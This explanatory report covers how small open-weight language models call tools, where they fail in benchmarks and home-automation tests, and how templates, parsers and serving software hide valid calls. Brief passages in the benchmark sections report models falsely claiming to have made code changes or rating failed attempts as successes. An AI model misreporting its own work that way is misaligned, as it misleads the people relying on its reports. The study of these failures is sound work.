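# Why small open-weight language models fail at using tools, and how far targeted training repairs them

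## How a language model calls a tool, and what counts as a small model

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one short piece (a token) at a time. It cannot look up a price, book a room or change a record in a database by itself. In tool calling, the model writes a structured request, and ordinary software runs the function named in the request and gives the result back to the model as text. An agent is a system that repeats this step until it has finished a task. Many developers would like to run agents on small models whose parameters anyone can download, because such models are cheap and can run on a company's own computers or even on a phone. But small models mishandle tools more often than large ones do, and their mistakes fall into a few recognisable kinds.

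### The loop

The software around the model is called the harness. It holds a tool schema for each tool it offers, which declares the tool's name, its purpose, and the names, types and rules of its arguments. Here is a simplified schema for a car-rental search in JSON, the plain-text data format that most harnesses use.

```json
{
  "name": "Search_Car_Rentals",
  "description": "List cars for hire near a pick-up point.",
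  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "pick_up_lat": {"type": "number", "description": "Latitude of the pick-up point"},
      "pick_up_lon": {"type": "number", "description": "Longitude of the pick-up point"},
      "pick_up_date": {"type": "string", "description": "Date as YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "drop_off_date": {"type": "string", "description": "Date as YYYY-MM-DD"},
      "driver_age": {"type": "integer", "description": "Age in years; 30 if omitted"}
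    },
    "required": ["pick_up_lat", "pick_up_lon", "pick_up_date", "drop_off_date"]
  }
}
```

A tool call that fits this schema names the function and supplies the four required arguments, each of the right type. The driver's age is optional.

```json
{
  "name": "Search_Car_Rentals",
  "arguments": {
    "pick_up_lat": 49.01,
    "pick_up_lon": 2.55,
    "pick_up_date": "2026-12-14",
    "drop_off_date": "2026-12-17"
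  }
}
```

A harness usually stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role such as "user" or "tool", but the model takes in one continuous string. The chat template, a fixed text pattern particular to each model, turns the list and the schemas into that string. *Let's build a tool-using agent*, a post on the blog Educated Guesswork, shows how much these patterns differ. It uses a modified version of Ollama, a program for running models on one's own computer, to print what each model receives. For Mistral Small, the template pasted the schemas in as JSON between two special markers. For gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the same schemas looked like type declarations in a programming language, with the descriptions as comments. The gpt-oss string also ended with the opening of the model's own turn, so that the most likely continuation was a reply.

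The model then continues the string. If the continuation is a call, it arrives as text in whatever format the model learned in training, sometimes after written-out reasoning. The parser, a piece of code in the harness or the serving software, has to find the call in that text and extract the function name and arguments. Red Hat, a software company, shows the same weather lookup in three model formats: JSON inside a pair of tags, bare JSON with the arguments under the label "parameters", and a single line that looks like a function call in code. A parser for the first format will miss the third. A parser that looks for "arguments" may pass the tool an empty set of values when the label is "parameters", and the tool then runs on the wrong input. Some parsers keep only the first of several calls. These failures can happen without raising an error, so it can be easy to mistake a fault in the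 parser for a fault in the model.

Studies therefore have to decide whether failures caused by the template or parser count against the model. *AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026), a 30-task test of tool use, accepted a call only if it arrived in the separate field that the serving software reserves for tool calls. JSON in the middle of ordinary text did not count as a call. That rule is fair for anyone about to deploy a model, but it scores the model together with its template and parser.

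After the parser finds a call, the harness looks up the function by name and runs it. The model never interacts with the function itself; in the Educated Guesswork demonstration, the "thermometer" was a line of code that always returned 25. The harness appends the result to the conversation as a new message and sends everything to the model again, including the schemas, because the model keeps nothing between requests. The harness can also return an error message in place of a result, so the model can correct its call. When the output contains no call, the harness shows it to the user and the loop ends. Tools that reach the harness through the Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's standard for connecting models to outside services, go through the same loop. The harness adds their schemas to the list, and nothing changes for the model.

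### A task with three calls

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs for Multi-Step Tool Orchestration*, built training tasks from the functions of the travel site Booking.com. One of their task patterns serves as a running example here. Suppose a user wants to know how much the first available rental car at Paris Charles de Gaulle airport would cost from 14 to 17 December. The model needs three tool calls to answer.

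| Call | Taken from the user's request | Taken from an earlier result | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Search_Car_Location` | the name of the airport | nothing | coordinates |
| `Search_Car_Rentals` | the dates | the coordinates | cars with their vehicle ids, and a search key |
| `Get_Packages` | nothing | the vehicle id and the search key | prices |

The second and third are dependent calls, meaning at least one argument must come from an earlier call's result. Cheng and colleagues write a call as a pair (*f*, *θ*), a function and its arguments, and the observation it returns as *o*. In a dependent call, *θ* = *φ*(*o*₁, …, *o*ₜ₋₁), where *φ* is the rule that picks the needed values out of everything returned so far. The model isn't given *φ* and has to infer it from the schemas and the shape of the results.

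One of the two dependencies is stricter than the other. A model may well reproduce an airport's coordinates from its training data and skip the location search without harm. But it has to copy a vehicle id such as 774442521 and the search key, which is a long string of letters and digits that the site generates for each search.

### Small, mid-size and frontier models

A model's size is usually measured by its number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. There is no agreed cut-off for "small". In *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, Sharma and Mehta (2025) put the range at 1 to 12 billion parameters and occasionally include models of about 20 billion. In this report, a small model has up to about 14 billion parameters, with 7 to 9 billion as the reference size, and a mid-size model has 20 to 32 billion. The 14 billion limit matches hardware requirements fairly well. Karmakar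 and Chatterjee price a rented machine at $1.50 an hour for a model of 7 to 14 billion parameters and $2.50 for one of 20 billion or more. The distinction also helps avoid a common mistake, because some of the best-known results for "small open-weight models" come from mid-size ones. For example, the strongest open-weight model in *AgentFloor* was a Gemma 4 with 26 billion parameters.

Memory is the practical limit on model size. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per parameter, or about 4 gigabytes compressed to 4 bits, not counting the working memory a long conversation needs. At the lower end, the 1.7-billion-parameter text model in Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) fits in about 1 gigabyte at 4 bits.

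An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and train further. The repairs depend on being able to train the model, because a team that can reach a model only over the internet can change its instructions and harness but can alter its parameters only in ways the owner allows. A frontier model is one of the strongest available when a study takes place, so the term is clear only with a model name and a date. In *ComplexFuncBench* (Zhong, Du and colleagues, 2025), the frontier models were GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Karmakar and Chatterjee, writing in May 2026, compared their open-weight models with GPT-5, which was nearly nine months old by then.

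Release dates matter just as much for small models. Many of the 7-billion-parameter chat models of 2023 and 2024 were trained for conversation but not for tool use. The template of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, for example, had no place for a list of tools or for a tool's result. Anyone who wanted a call from such a model had to describe a format in the prompt and extract the JSON from the reply. During 2024 small models with tool training became common, among them Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and GLM-4 9B, but each of these three completed fewer than one in ten of the tasks that Zhong and colleagues set.

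Several model families released in 2025 and 2026, including Alibaba's Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, Mistral AI's Ministral 3, Google's Gemma 4 and IBM's Granite 4, come in small versions with tool calling built into the chat template. Karmakar and Chatterjee excluded any model that wrote its calls into ordinary text, and 16 open-weight models still qualified, the smallest with 0.27 billion parameters. Makers now also design small models specifically for tool use. NVIDIA (2026) built Nemotron 3.5 Bolt on Google's Gemma 4 E4B for multi-turn tool use in voice assistants, game characters and household devices, and users can turn written-out reasoning on for hard requests and off for speed. A weakness measured in a 2023 chat model may therefore be poor evidence about a 2026 one, and much of the research on tool-calling failures used models from the years between.

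People choose small models for cost, speed and privacy. An agent makes many model calls for each request, so sending each one to a frontier model is expensive. Karmakar and Chatterjee observe that most of these calls are short and routine, such as a search, a lookup or a form submission. They put the cost of a passed task at about three cents for GPT-5 and less than a twentieth of a cent for a 3-billion-parameter Granite 4 on a desktop Mac, though the Granite model passed only 40% of its runs, against about 60% for GPT-5. The Granite model also took about 3 seconds per passed task, compared with about 41 for GPT-5. A model on the user's own machine keeps the conversation there, but its tools may still send data elsewhere. In the car-rental task, the dates and the airport go to the booking site whichever model writes the call.

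### What the scores measure

Validity is the weakest requirement for a tool call. Zhong and colleagues check that the function is on the list, that every required argument is present, and that each argument has the right type. A call to `Get_Packages` with the placeholder "vehicle_id_here" as the vehicle id passes all three checks, because the id only has to be a string.

Exact match is stricter because every argument must equal the value in a reference answer. It catches "vehicle_id_here", but it also fails calls over harmless differences. A call that gives the city as "NY" fails against a reference with "New York", and a call that spells out a default value fails against one that leaves it out. To allow for such differences, Zhong and colleagues also accept a call if it returns the same result as the reference call, or if GPT-4o, acting as a judge, decides that the two mean the same thing.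 The same outputs will score higher under their rules than under pure exact match, so scores from different papers are rarely directly comparable, even when both are called "call accuracy".

Call accuracy is the share of individual calls that are correct. The share of tasks completed is a stricter measure, because one bad call can make the whole task fail. If each of three calls has a 90% chance of being correct, independently of the others, the chance that all three are correct is only about 73%. Cheng and colleagues use turn accuracy, which falls between these two measures in strictness. A turn is one step of the model's work and contains one call or several in parallel. Turn accuracy counts how many turns in a row the model gets right from the start, as a share of all the turns the tasks require. A model that finds the airport and the cars and then sends "vehicle_id_here" to `Get_Packages`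 has made three valid calls, two of them exact matches. Its call accuracy and turn accuracy are both two thirds, but it has not completed the task.

Studies even define "completed" differently. In *AgentFloor*, a run passes only if the final answer is right, the required submission goes through, the model calls the tools in the required order, and it avoids forbidden behaviours such as repeating an identical call. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, require the executed actions to match the reference exactly, but let the model recover from calls that the harness rejects. Studies also calculate cost per success differently. Sharma and Mehta divide total cost by the number of outputs that fit the schema and run without error, so a well-formed search for the wrong airport counts as a success. Karmakar and Chatterjee divide by passed tasks. Neither figure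 includes the cost of any damage a failed run might do.

The benchmarks that supply these scores fall roughly into four types:

- Single-call tests, such as API-Bank and the original parts of the Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), give one request and compare the resulting call with a reference; newer versions of BFCL add web search and memory tasks.
- Chained-call tests, such as *ComplexFuncBench* with its 1,000 travel requests averaging about five calls each, check a whole series of dependent calls.
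- Simulated environments, such as τ-bench, AppWorld and ToolSandbox, let an agent act on a mock customer-service system or set of apps and judge mainly the state it leaves behind.
- Controlled tests change one thing at a time: *AgentFloor* raises the difficulty over six tiers, and Liu and colleagues offer the same 2,748 tasks through as many as 32 equivalent sets of tools.

### Where the loop breaks

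In the car-rental task, a small model can go wrong at nearly every step. It may call a tool that does not exist, such as `Find_Cars`, or a real tool that does the wrong job. It may break the declared format by leaving out a required argument, sending a number as text, or producing invalid JSON. It may write a placeholder instead of looking up the value, make up a plausible vehicle id, or put correct values in the wrong arguments, for example by swapping latitude and longitude. Across several calls, it may lose the search key, call the functions out of order, or stop after the list of cars and answer as though it had the price. A model that avoids all these errors with one set of tools may still fail when a developer merges or renames them, even though the underlying actions are the same, a weakness Liu and colleagues call schema bias.

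## Where small models match frontier models and where they fall behind

How often a small model makes these errors depends heavily on the task. Many small models handle a single lookup nearly as well as a frontier model, but almost every model, large ones included, fails at a ten-step plan with several conditions. Karmakar and Chatterjee built *AgentFloor* to find where between these extremes a small model stops being good enough.

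### Six levels of difficulty

Each of the benchmark's six tiers has five tasks and adds one new demand:

- **No tools:** the model follows instructions and answers in text.
- **One call:** it calls a single tool.
- **Chain:** it makes two calls, the second dependent on the first.
- **Branch:** the right next call depends on what an earlier call returned, as it would if the car-rental user asked to try another airport whenever the first car cost too much.
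- **Several sources:** it combines results from different places and recovers when they conflict.
- **Long plan:** it makes 8 to 12 calls and has to keep to the same set of constraints throughout.

All tasks use the same eight simple tools over a small invented database, so no run can fail because a website was down. The limit on steps rises from one in the easiest tier to ten in the hardest. Karmakar and Chatterjee ran each of the 16 open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, 25 times on each task, using five wordings of every request. With the GPT-5 runs and some follow-up experiments, the total came to 16,542 scored runs. These are the percentages of runs that ten of the open-weight models and GPT-5 passed:

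| Model | No tools | One call | Chain | Branch | Several sources | Long plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 44 | 68 | 80 | 40 | 32 | 0 |
| Granite 4 3B | 84 | 80 | 56 | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 68 | 96 | 76 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 92 | 76 | 72 | 20 | 36 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75 | 84 | 84 | 56 | 16 | 16 |
| Qwen3 8B | 80 | 76 | 64 | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 49 | 24 | 28 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
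| Qwen3 14B | 88 | 92 | 84 | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma 4 26B (mid-size) | 100 | 96 | 72 | 59 | 32 | 0 |
| Qwen3 32B (mid-size) | 76 | 96 | 72 | 36 | 9 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 80 | 98 | 82 | 51 | 42 | 10 |

Seven of the eight models between 3 and 14 billion parameters passed 76 to 96% of the single-call runs and 56 to 84% of the chains. Only one of them, Ministral 3 8B, passed more than a third of the branching runs. GPT-5 also lost about 30 percentage points between chains and branches, though the small models usually lost more. No model passed more than 16% of the long plans.

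Karmakar and Chatterjee apply a stricter rule for choosing a model. They count a model as reliable at 80% only if the lower end of its 95% confidence interval is above 80%. A 3-billion-parameter model meets that standard for single calls, but no open-weight model meets it for chains. For branches and everything harder, no open-weight model meets even a 60% standard.

Those intervals are too narrow for judging how a model would do on other tasks. Karmakar and Chatterjee computed them by resampling wordings and repeat runs of the same five tasks, so they mainly measure how consistent a model is on those five. Ministral 3 8B's 16% on long plans is 20 passes in 125 runs, which is what a model would get if it usually solved one task and never solved the other four.

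In Karmakar and Chatterjee's main result, the mid-size Gemma 4 26B passed 60.0% of 270 matched runs and GPT-5 passed 59.6%. The gap is well within the 10-point margin they had set in advance for calling two models equivalent. But GPT-5's nine failures in the no-tools tier all came from one incident-summary task, where its technical wording did not match the checker's keywords. They argue that the checker was fair because smaller models passed the same task. If it had accepted those nine answers, GPT-5 would have passed about 63% of runs, which is still close to Gemma's rate.

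### The same score for different reasons

Karmakar and Chatterjee sorted every failed run into one of eight categories: inventing a tool, making a malformed call, running out of steps, stopping early after at least two successful calls, stopping after at most one call, calling the wrong tool, finishing only part of the task, and any other failure. Each run gets the first label that fits, in roughly that order, so a run that invented a tool and then ran out of steps counts only as inventing a tool.

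The two models with equal totals failed in very different ways on the long plans. Gemma 4 26B ran out of steps in 41% of its runs, invented a tool in 36%, and stopped early after some successful calls in 23%. GPT-5 never invented a tool and ran out of steps in only 8% of its runs. It stopped after a few successful calls in 39%, stopped after one call or none in 24%, and finished only part of the job in 18%. A developer couldn't tell from the totals alone that Gemma needs help with tool names and GPT-5 needs to be kept from stopping early.

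*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) found differences just as large among small models. Its test has 750 questions that need a tool and 250 that don't. In the first group, the tool returns a value that contradicts what a model has probably memorised, which makes answers from memory easy to identify. Qwen3.5 9B failed to make a valid call on 26% of the questions that needed one, but when it did call, it nearly always used the result. Llama 3.1 8B skipped the tool less often, on 21%, but then ignored the returned value in 30% of cases. It also called a tool on 98% of the questions that needed none. Telling a model to use its tools more might therefore help Qwen3.5 9B, but it would not help Llama 3.1 8B.

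In *Blind Spots*, Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026) appear to reach the opposite conclusion for command-line tasks. They had GPT-5 label failed runs and found the same leading faults in two 9-billion-parameter models and in GLM-5.2, an open-weight frontier model with 744 billion parameters. All three repeated steps, disobeyed the task's instructions and checked their work poorly, and the small models did all of these more often. The disagreement is probably smaller than it seems, because Suvarna and colleagues used broad labels and allowed several per run, while Karmakar and Chatterjee allowed one. A broad label such as "repeats steps" can cover many different causes.

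### Prompt changes help one model at a time

If the faults differ, the same fix shouldn't work everywhere. Karmakar and Chatterjee tested this with four changes that didn't alter the models' parameters.

The largest improvement came from adding one instruction, "you MUST call submit_decision", to the system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request). On one of the long-plan tasks, it took Ministral 3 8B from 0 passes in 5 runs to 5 in 5. The model had already been making the right calls in the right order, but it wrote its answer as ordinary text instead of submitting it. Gemma 4 26B, Qwen3 32B, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini all stayed at 0 in 5 with the same instruction because they went wrong before they had anything to submit.

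Doubling the step limit raised GPT-5's passes on that task from 1 in 9 to 4 in 9. It made no difference on the other nine tasks in the two hardest tiers, where GPT-5 had been stopping before it reached the limit. Karmakar and Chatterjee expect that extra steps would only give Gemma 4 26B more chances to invent tools, but they didn't test this.

On two-call chains, turning off written-out reasoning raised the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's score by 12 points but lowered the 8-billion model's by 9 and the 14-billion model's by 12. Karmakar and Chatterjee infer from the transcripts that the smaller models needed the reasoning to work out the chain, while the largest could produce the chain without it and used its output allowance on reasoning.

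The last change, in which Karmakar and Chatterjee told the models to plan first, then act, then submit, lowered the overall score of all four models they tried it on, by 5 points for Gemma 4 26B, 6 for Qwen3 32B, 14 for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and 33 for Ministral 3 8B. It had looked like the safest change because it ought to reduce early stopping, but the planning phase included an instruction not to call any tools yet. In the transcripts from Ministral, the model followed that instruction, wrote a careful plan, and then gave a final answer without moving on to the acting phase.

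I would put more weight on the plan-first result, which covers the whole benchmark and four models, than on the submission result, which comes from five runs of one task.

### Size is a weak guide

Ministral 3 14B scored below the 8-billion-parameter version in every tier, including 24% against 84% on single calls. A fault in how the serving software formats tools could explain some of that gap, but not all of it, because the larger model also did worse with no tools at all (49% against 75%). Karmakar and Chatterjee say they don't fully understand the result. Mistral Small 3.2, with 24 billion parameters, passed 93% of single-call runs but only 16% of chains, and they suspect that its tool template was incompatible with the test's tool-calling path.

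*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) refers to a similar reversal in an earlier comparison on 18 file-producing tasks, where a 4.7-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 beat a model with 35.5 billion. The larger model is a mixture of experts that activates only about 3 billion parameters for each token, so its total size is a better guide to its memory use than to its ability. In Soni's test, Llama 3.1 70B called a tool on 78% of the questions that needed none, while Qwen2.5 72B, a model of similar size, never did.

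Models of nearly equal size can also perform very differently. *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026), a report on a family of open models from an institute at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, compared five models of 3 to 4 billion parameters on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 hard command-line tasks. Scores ranged from 3.7% for Nemotron 3 Nano 4B to 39.7% for the team's own 3.7-billion-parameter model, which also beat the larger Gemma 4 12B, at 27.3%. The team chose the comparison, which may account for some of the margin but is unlikely to account for a tenfold spread. At this scale, how developers train a model for agent work matters more than a few billion parameters.

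The same model's score changes with its harness, the software around it. Suvarna and colleagues found that Qwen3.5 9B passed 43% of an easier set of command-line tasks in one harness and 25% in another. Schema bias also causes such differences.

### Newer frontier models and longer tasks

GPT-5 was the only frontier model that Karmakar and Chatterjee tested in enough runs for a paired comparison, and newer models have since overtaken it. More recent results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 are much worse for small models. In October 2026 the best frontier systems on its leaderboard reached 87.4%, against 28.8% for the strongest small models that Suvarna and colleagues cite. A month later, the K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model raised the small-model figure to 44.6%. In the team's comparisons, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both at their highest reasoning setting, scored 80.9% and 80.5%. Qwen3.8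 27B, a mid-size open model, reached 79.8%, so the large gap at the end of 2026 was between small and mid-size models rather than between open and closed ones.

The gap between small and frontier models is smaller on τ³-Banking, a customer-service test in the τ-bench line, because no model does well. The K2 Team's 7-billion-parameter model scored 25.8%, compared with 37.3% for Claude Sonnet 5. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 31.1% at its highest reasoning setting and 17.7% at medium. Qwen3.5 9B and Granite 4.2 8B, which are more typical of small models, scored 7.0% and 7.6%. These results fit the pattern in *AgentFloor*, where the gap on the hardest tier is narrow only because the frontier model also fails most of it.

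Suvarna and colleagues tested how much of the gap closes with repeated tries by giving each model 32 attempts at 100 of the easier command-line tasks. On a single attempt, GLM-5.2 passed 72.8% and Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5 9B trained further for terminal work, passed 55.1%. When a task counted as solved if any of the 32 attempts succeeded, GLM-5.2 solved 92.0% and Tmax-9B solved 84.0%. So the small model can often do tasks that it doesn't complete reliably.

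Small models fall behind at recognizing which attempts succeeded. Picking at random from 32 attempts by Qwen3.5 9B gave a correct one 42% of the time, and a perfect judge would have found one 85% of the time. Tmax-9B picked a correct attempt 55.4% of the time, and GLM-5.2 did so 64.6% of the time from the same attempts. On one task, Qwen3.5 9B succeeded once in 32 attempts but rated 31 of them as successes. The small models were also worse at predicting their own success rates. GLM-5.2 overestimated its rate by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5 9B by 38.

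A small model gains a lot when something outside it can show whether a step worked. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) tested local models on 15 tasks with public-transport and city data, such as cleaning tables and writing scripts. It compared answering in one go with working in a loop where the model could inspect files, run code and revise. The loop raised pass rates by 24 to 65 percentage points among Qwen models above 2 billion parameters. A 4-billion-parameter model reached 77.3%, a 9-billion one 80.0% and a 12-billion one 81.3%, while the best local set-up reached 98.7%.

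Without checks on the output, a failed run can look successful. Wang and Huang ran models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters in five harnesses, and 127 of 357 usable runs produced none of the files the task asked for. In 85 of those 127, the program ended normally, with no warning that the files were missing. The share of runs that produced none of the files ranged from 6% to 69% across harnesses, though Wang and Huang built the harness with the lowest rate.

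*8B LLMs can almost do basic agentic coding* (2026), a blog post from September, describes the same thing on a single coding task. The model has to find its way around a repository and make one simple change to the structure of the code, which takes a few tool calls. The models ran on a laptop, compressed to 4 bits, with ten attempts each:

| Model | Passed | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Granite 4.2 8B | 8 of 10 | once made no change; once looped for an hour and broke the file |
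| Ornith 1.5 9B | 6 of 10 | twice made no change; twice made a change that failed the tests |
| Granite 4.2 3B | 0 of 10 | only read files or updated its plan, then usually claimed to have made the change |
| LFM 2.5 2.6B | 0 of 10 | confused two similar file names and sent malformed arguments |
| Qwen 3.8 4B Distill | 0 of 10 | wrote suggested code without calling any tool |

The blogger had run the same test in December 2025, when every local model scored zero, and again in April 2026, when two models of 26 and 35 billion parameters passed nine times in ten. The minimum workable size fell from about 26 billion parameters to about 8 billion in five months. But the test covers only one task with ten attempts, and a score of 8 out of 10 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 50% to above 90%. The blogger also found the 8-billion-parameter models too slow for regular use,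 with a first request of about 11,000 tokens, mostly instructions and tool descriptions.

### Single calls in a working home

Most calls in a real agent are not ten-step plans. Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model*, took an open-source home-automation system and scored each type of model call in it separately. A first call sorts the user's request into one of four kinds. Another labels the action wanted, and a third turns a request such as "turn off the TV" into commands for devices in that particular building. Two more plan an automation and write the Python code for it. The 280 test cases come from a real household and a real office. These are some of the scores, in percent:

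| Model | Sort request | Label action | Control devices | Plan | Write code | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 2B | 61 | 79 | 62 | 30 | 36 | 53 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 92 | 93 | 51 | 52 | 38 | 58 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92 | 96 | 82 | 50 | 80 | 79 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 86 | 89 | 96 | 76 | 84 | 88 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92 | 96 | 95 | 88 | 80 | 91 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81 | 93 | 93 | 82 | 94 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 93 | 99 | 84 | 100 | 95 |

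Comparing case by case, Kasnesis and colleagues found a statistically significant gap between Gemma 4 26B and the two Claude models only in writing code. With 28 to 116 cases per type of call, the test could easily miss a real difference of a few points. In device control, Claude Sonnet 5 did better than Gemma 4 26B on all five cases where their results differed. They did not run the test on the small models, but Gemma 4 12B is close to the larger Gemma on everything except planning.

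Gemma 4 26B matched the Claude models at writing ordinary Python but lost points where the system has its own unusual rules, such as which functions the code must wait for. It did so even though the prompt explains those rules with correct and incorrect examples. A small model's trouble here seems to be with following an unfamiliar interface, and a tool schema is also an unfamiliar interface.

Device control is the clearest example of how a single accuracy figure can mislead. In 39 of the 116 cases, the right response was to do nothing, mostly because the building didn't have the device. Gemma 4 E2B sent a command in 87% of those cases, and Qwen3.5 2B in 67%. Qwen3.5 4B made the opposite error, returning an empty list for 73% of the requests it should have carried out. Qwen3.5 0.8B returned an empty list every time, so it handled every impossible request correctly without distinguishing them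 from the others. Restricting the output to devices that exist would not have prevented most of the wrong commands, because 53 of the 70 named a real device in the building that the user hadn't asked for.

Kasnesis and colleagues then ran the live system on 46 requests, and a person who knew which set-up was running judged whether the right thing happened. With Claude Sonnet 5 handling every call, 40 requests succeeded, at a cost of $2.47. With Sonnet only planning and writing code, and local models doing the rest, 39 succeeded for $0.70. With local models throughout, 36 succeeded. The device-control figure they quote for the local models is Gemma 4 26B's, so these results are evidence for mid-size models more than small ones. The saving is large because local models already do device control well, and it accounted for 81% of the cost in the offline test. Each device-control call includes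 a list of every device in the building, which averages about 28,000 tokens.

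## Calls that name the wrong tool or break its format

Most of the wrong commands in the home-automation test named a real device, so the system could carry them out. Small models also write many calls that no harness can run, and sometimes write no call when the task needs one.

### Four faults

In the car-rental task, the four faults could look like this:

| Fault | What the model writes | What happens |
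|---|---|---|
| No call | "A small car should cost about €120 for three days." | The harness shows the guess to the user and the loop ends. |
| Unreadable format | A correct call to `Search_Car_Location`, but as JSON in a code block inside an ordinary reply | The parser finds no call, so the user sees the JSON. |
| Nonexistent tool | A call to `Find_Cars` | The harness returns an error. |
| Broken schema | A call to `Search_Car_Rentals` with "Paris CDG" as the latitude | The harness or the tool returns an error. |

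Missing calls and unreadable calls are the hardest errors to catch, because the harness receives both as a normal reply with an empty list of calls.

In *What Happens When Local LLMs Fail at Tool Calling*, the developer kuroko asked seven local models to read a five-line file and add a function to it, which takes two tool calls. Qwen2.5 7B read the file and then asked whether it should make the edit. Qwen2.5-Coder 14B printed its call to the file-reading tool as JSON text and never made a real call. Each model tried this one task only once, so the results illustrate these failures but don't show how often they happen.

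Whether a model calls a tool can depend on the test. In *IntentKV* (2026), a study of ways to save memory during agent runs, Llama 3.1 8B never called the search tool on search questions and answered from memory. In Soni's test, the same model called a tool on nearly every question that needed none. Mistral Small 3.2, a mid-size model with built-in tool calling, also made no calls in *IntentKV*, even when told it must search. Karmakar and Chatterjee had already suspected that a template fault caused that model's low scores.

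*PDE-Agents* (2026), which describes a system for running engineering simulations, reports that Qwen3-Coder-Next sometimes encoded its arguments twice, so the tool received text containing JSON instead of the JSON object itself. *GroupTravelBench* (2026), a test of planning trips for several people, excluded MiniMax-M2.5 because so many of its calls had malformed JSON or missing fields. It also excluded Llama 3 and Llama 3.3, which mostly failed to produce the required call format.

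A wrong tool name often comes from the prompt. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, gave Llama 3.1 8B 100 programming problems and one tool, `run_tests`, which takes source code and tests it. On 23 problems, the model called the function it was supposed to write, such as `check_password_strength`, as though it were already a tool. The model still made 22 wrong calls with an explicit warning in the schema, and it made 59 when told to write out its reasoning first.

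These four faults cover most of the ways a call can fail before it runs. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, cites an older list of seven tool-use errors that also includes wrong argument values and needless repetition. Calls with those two errors usually do run.

### Serving software that hides good calls

When the Qwen2.5-Coder call was printed as text, kuroko classified it as a mistake by the model, but Wang and Sang's experiments on the same model family suggest that the surrounding software caused much of the problem.

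They ran Qwen2.5-Coder 7B on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, with the template and parser that vLLM's documentation lists for the Qwen2.5 family. On a set of single-call tasks from BFCL the model scored 0.00. With a template and parser that a community developer had made for Qwen2.5-Coder, the same model scored 0.96. Wang and Sang then tested all four combinations of template and parser on 200 requests:

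| | Documented template | Dedicated template |
|---|---|---|
| Documented parser | 0 calls read | 0 calls read |
| Dedicated parser | 0 calls read | 196 calls read |

Replacing only one of the two parts fixed nothing, so a developer who tried one change at a time could easily conclude that the model could not call tools. But the original setup's output already contained most of the right calls. Wang and Sang took 100 of the replies that had scored zero and extracted the JSON with a separate program, without rerunning the model. They recovered 97 calls that fit the schema, and 92 passed BFCL's official check. The documented parser had no bug, but it looks for calls between particular tags, which Qwen2.5-Coder leaves out.

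The mismatch also distorts comparisons between models of different sizes. On the programming problems, the server reported zero calls for every Qwen2.5-Coder model from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A pattern search of the raw text found calls in 0, 4, 21, 36 and 80 of 100 replies as the models got larger, so the server missed more calls from the larger models. It missed at most 2 calls in 100 from four Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, whose format matches the parser.

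Fixing the template and parser does not make a weak model good at using tools. On 115 customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the new template and parser raised the number of calls that ran from 0 to 636, but the number of solved tasks rose only from 7 to 10, a difference that could be due to chance. At 1.5 billion parameters, a more tolerant parser recovered 52 calls from 100 replies, but none named the right tool. Wang and Sang also trained the 7-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning twice, changing only the parser. The model's tool ran 10 times in training with the mismatched parser and 16,844 times with the matching one. On 542 new problems, the two trained models passed about as many, 430 and 427.

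Sometimes the request never reaches the model. Tang and Zheng (2026), in *Measuring the Serving Stack Instead of the Model*, sent the same request for a tool call to four serving programs. Ollama checked a setting in each model's template and rejected any request with tools for Phi-3 and Gemma 3, while llama.cpp ran the same model files without an error. vLLM refused the request for every model by default, because the operator has to switch tool calling on and name a parser. SGLang accepted the request but returned the call as plain text unless the operator had named a parser.

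When Ollama rejected a request, Tang and Zheng's harness retried several times and then saved a general error sentence as though the model had written it. An analyst who counted tool calls in the saved conversations would have scored Phi-3 and Gemma 3 at 0%, although neither had processed a single request. To avoid mistaking rejections for model failures, Tang and Zheng sorted each turn into one of five groups: a valid call, a call to a nonexistent tool, text that the parser could not read, an ordinary reply, and no response from the model.

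They also found that the default way of passing tools understates the ability of some models that Ollama accepts. Adding a plain-text list of the tools and the expected format to the prompt raised the average share of valid calls from 23% to 82% for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and from 59% to 89% for the 7B version. Llama 3.2 3B also improved with the extra text, from 60% to 82%, but fell to 44% when the text replaced the built-in channel for tools. These figures are imprecise because they come from eight runs of one task. Qwen2.5-Coder 0.5B scored 34% in one setup when each run counted equally, but 85% when all turns were pooled, because one run repeated valid calls for 41 turns.

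Faults can also arise between parts that look compatible. In *IntentKV*, GLM-4 9B produced garbage because SGLang's GLM parser was written for a later release with a different format. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in serving software, includes an intermediary program that gave every piece of output the same index number. Ollama had sent several parallel calls correctly, but the program merged them into one malformed string.

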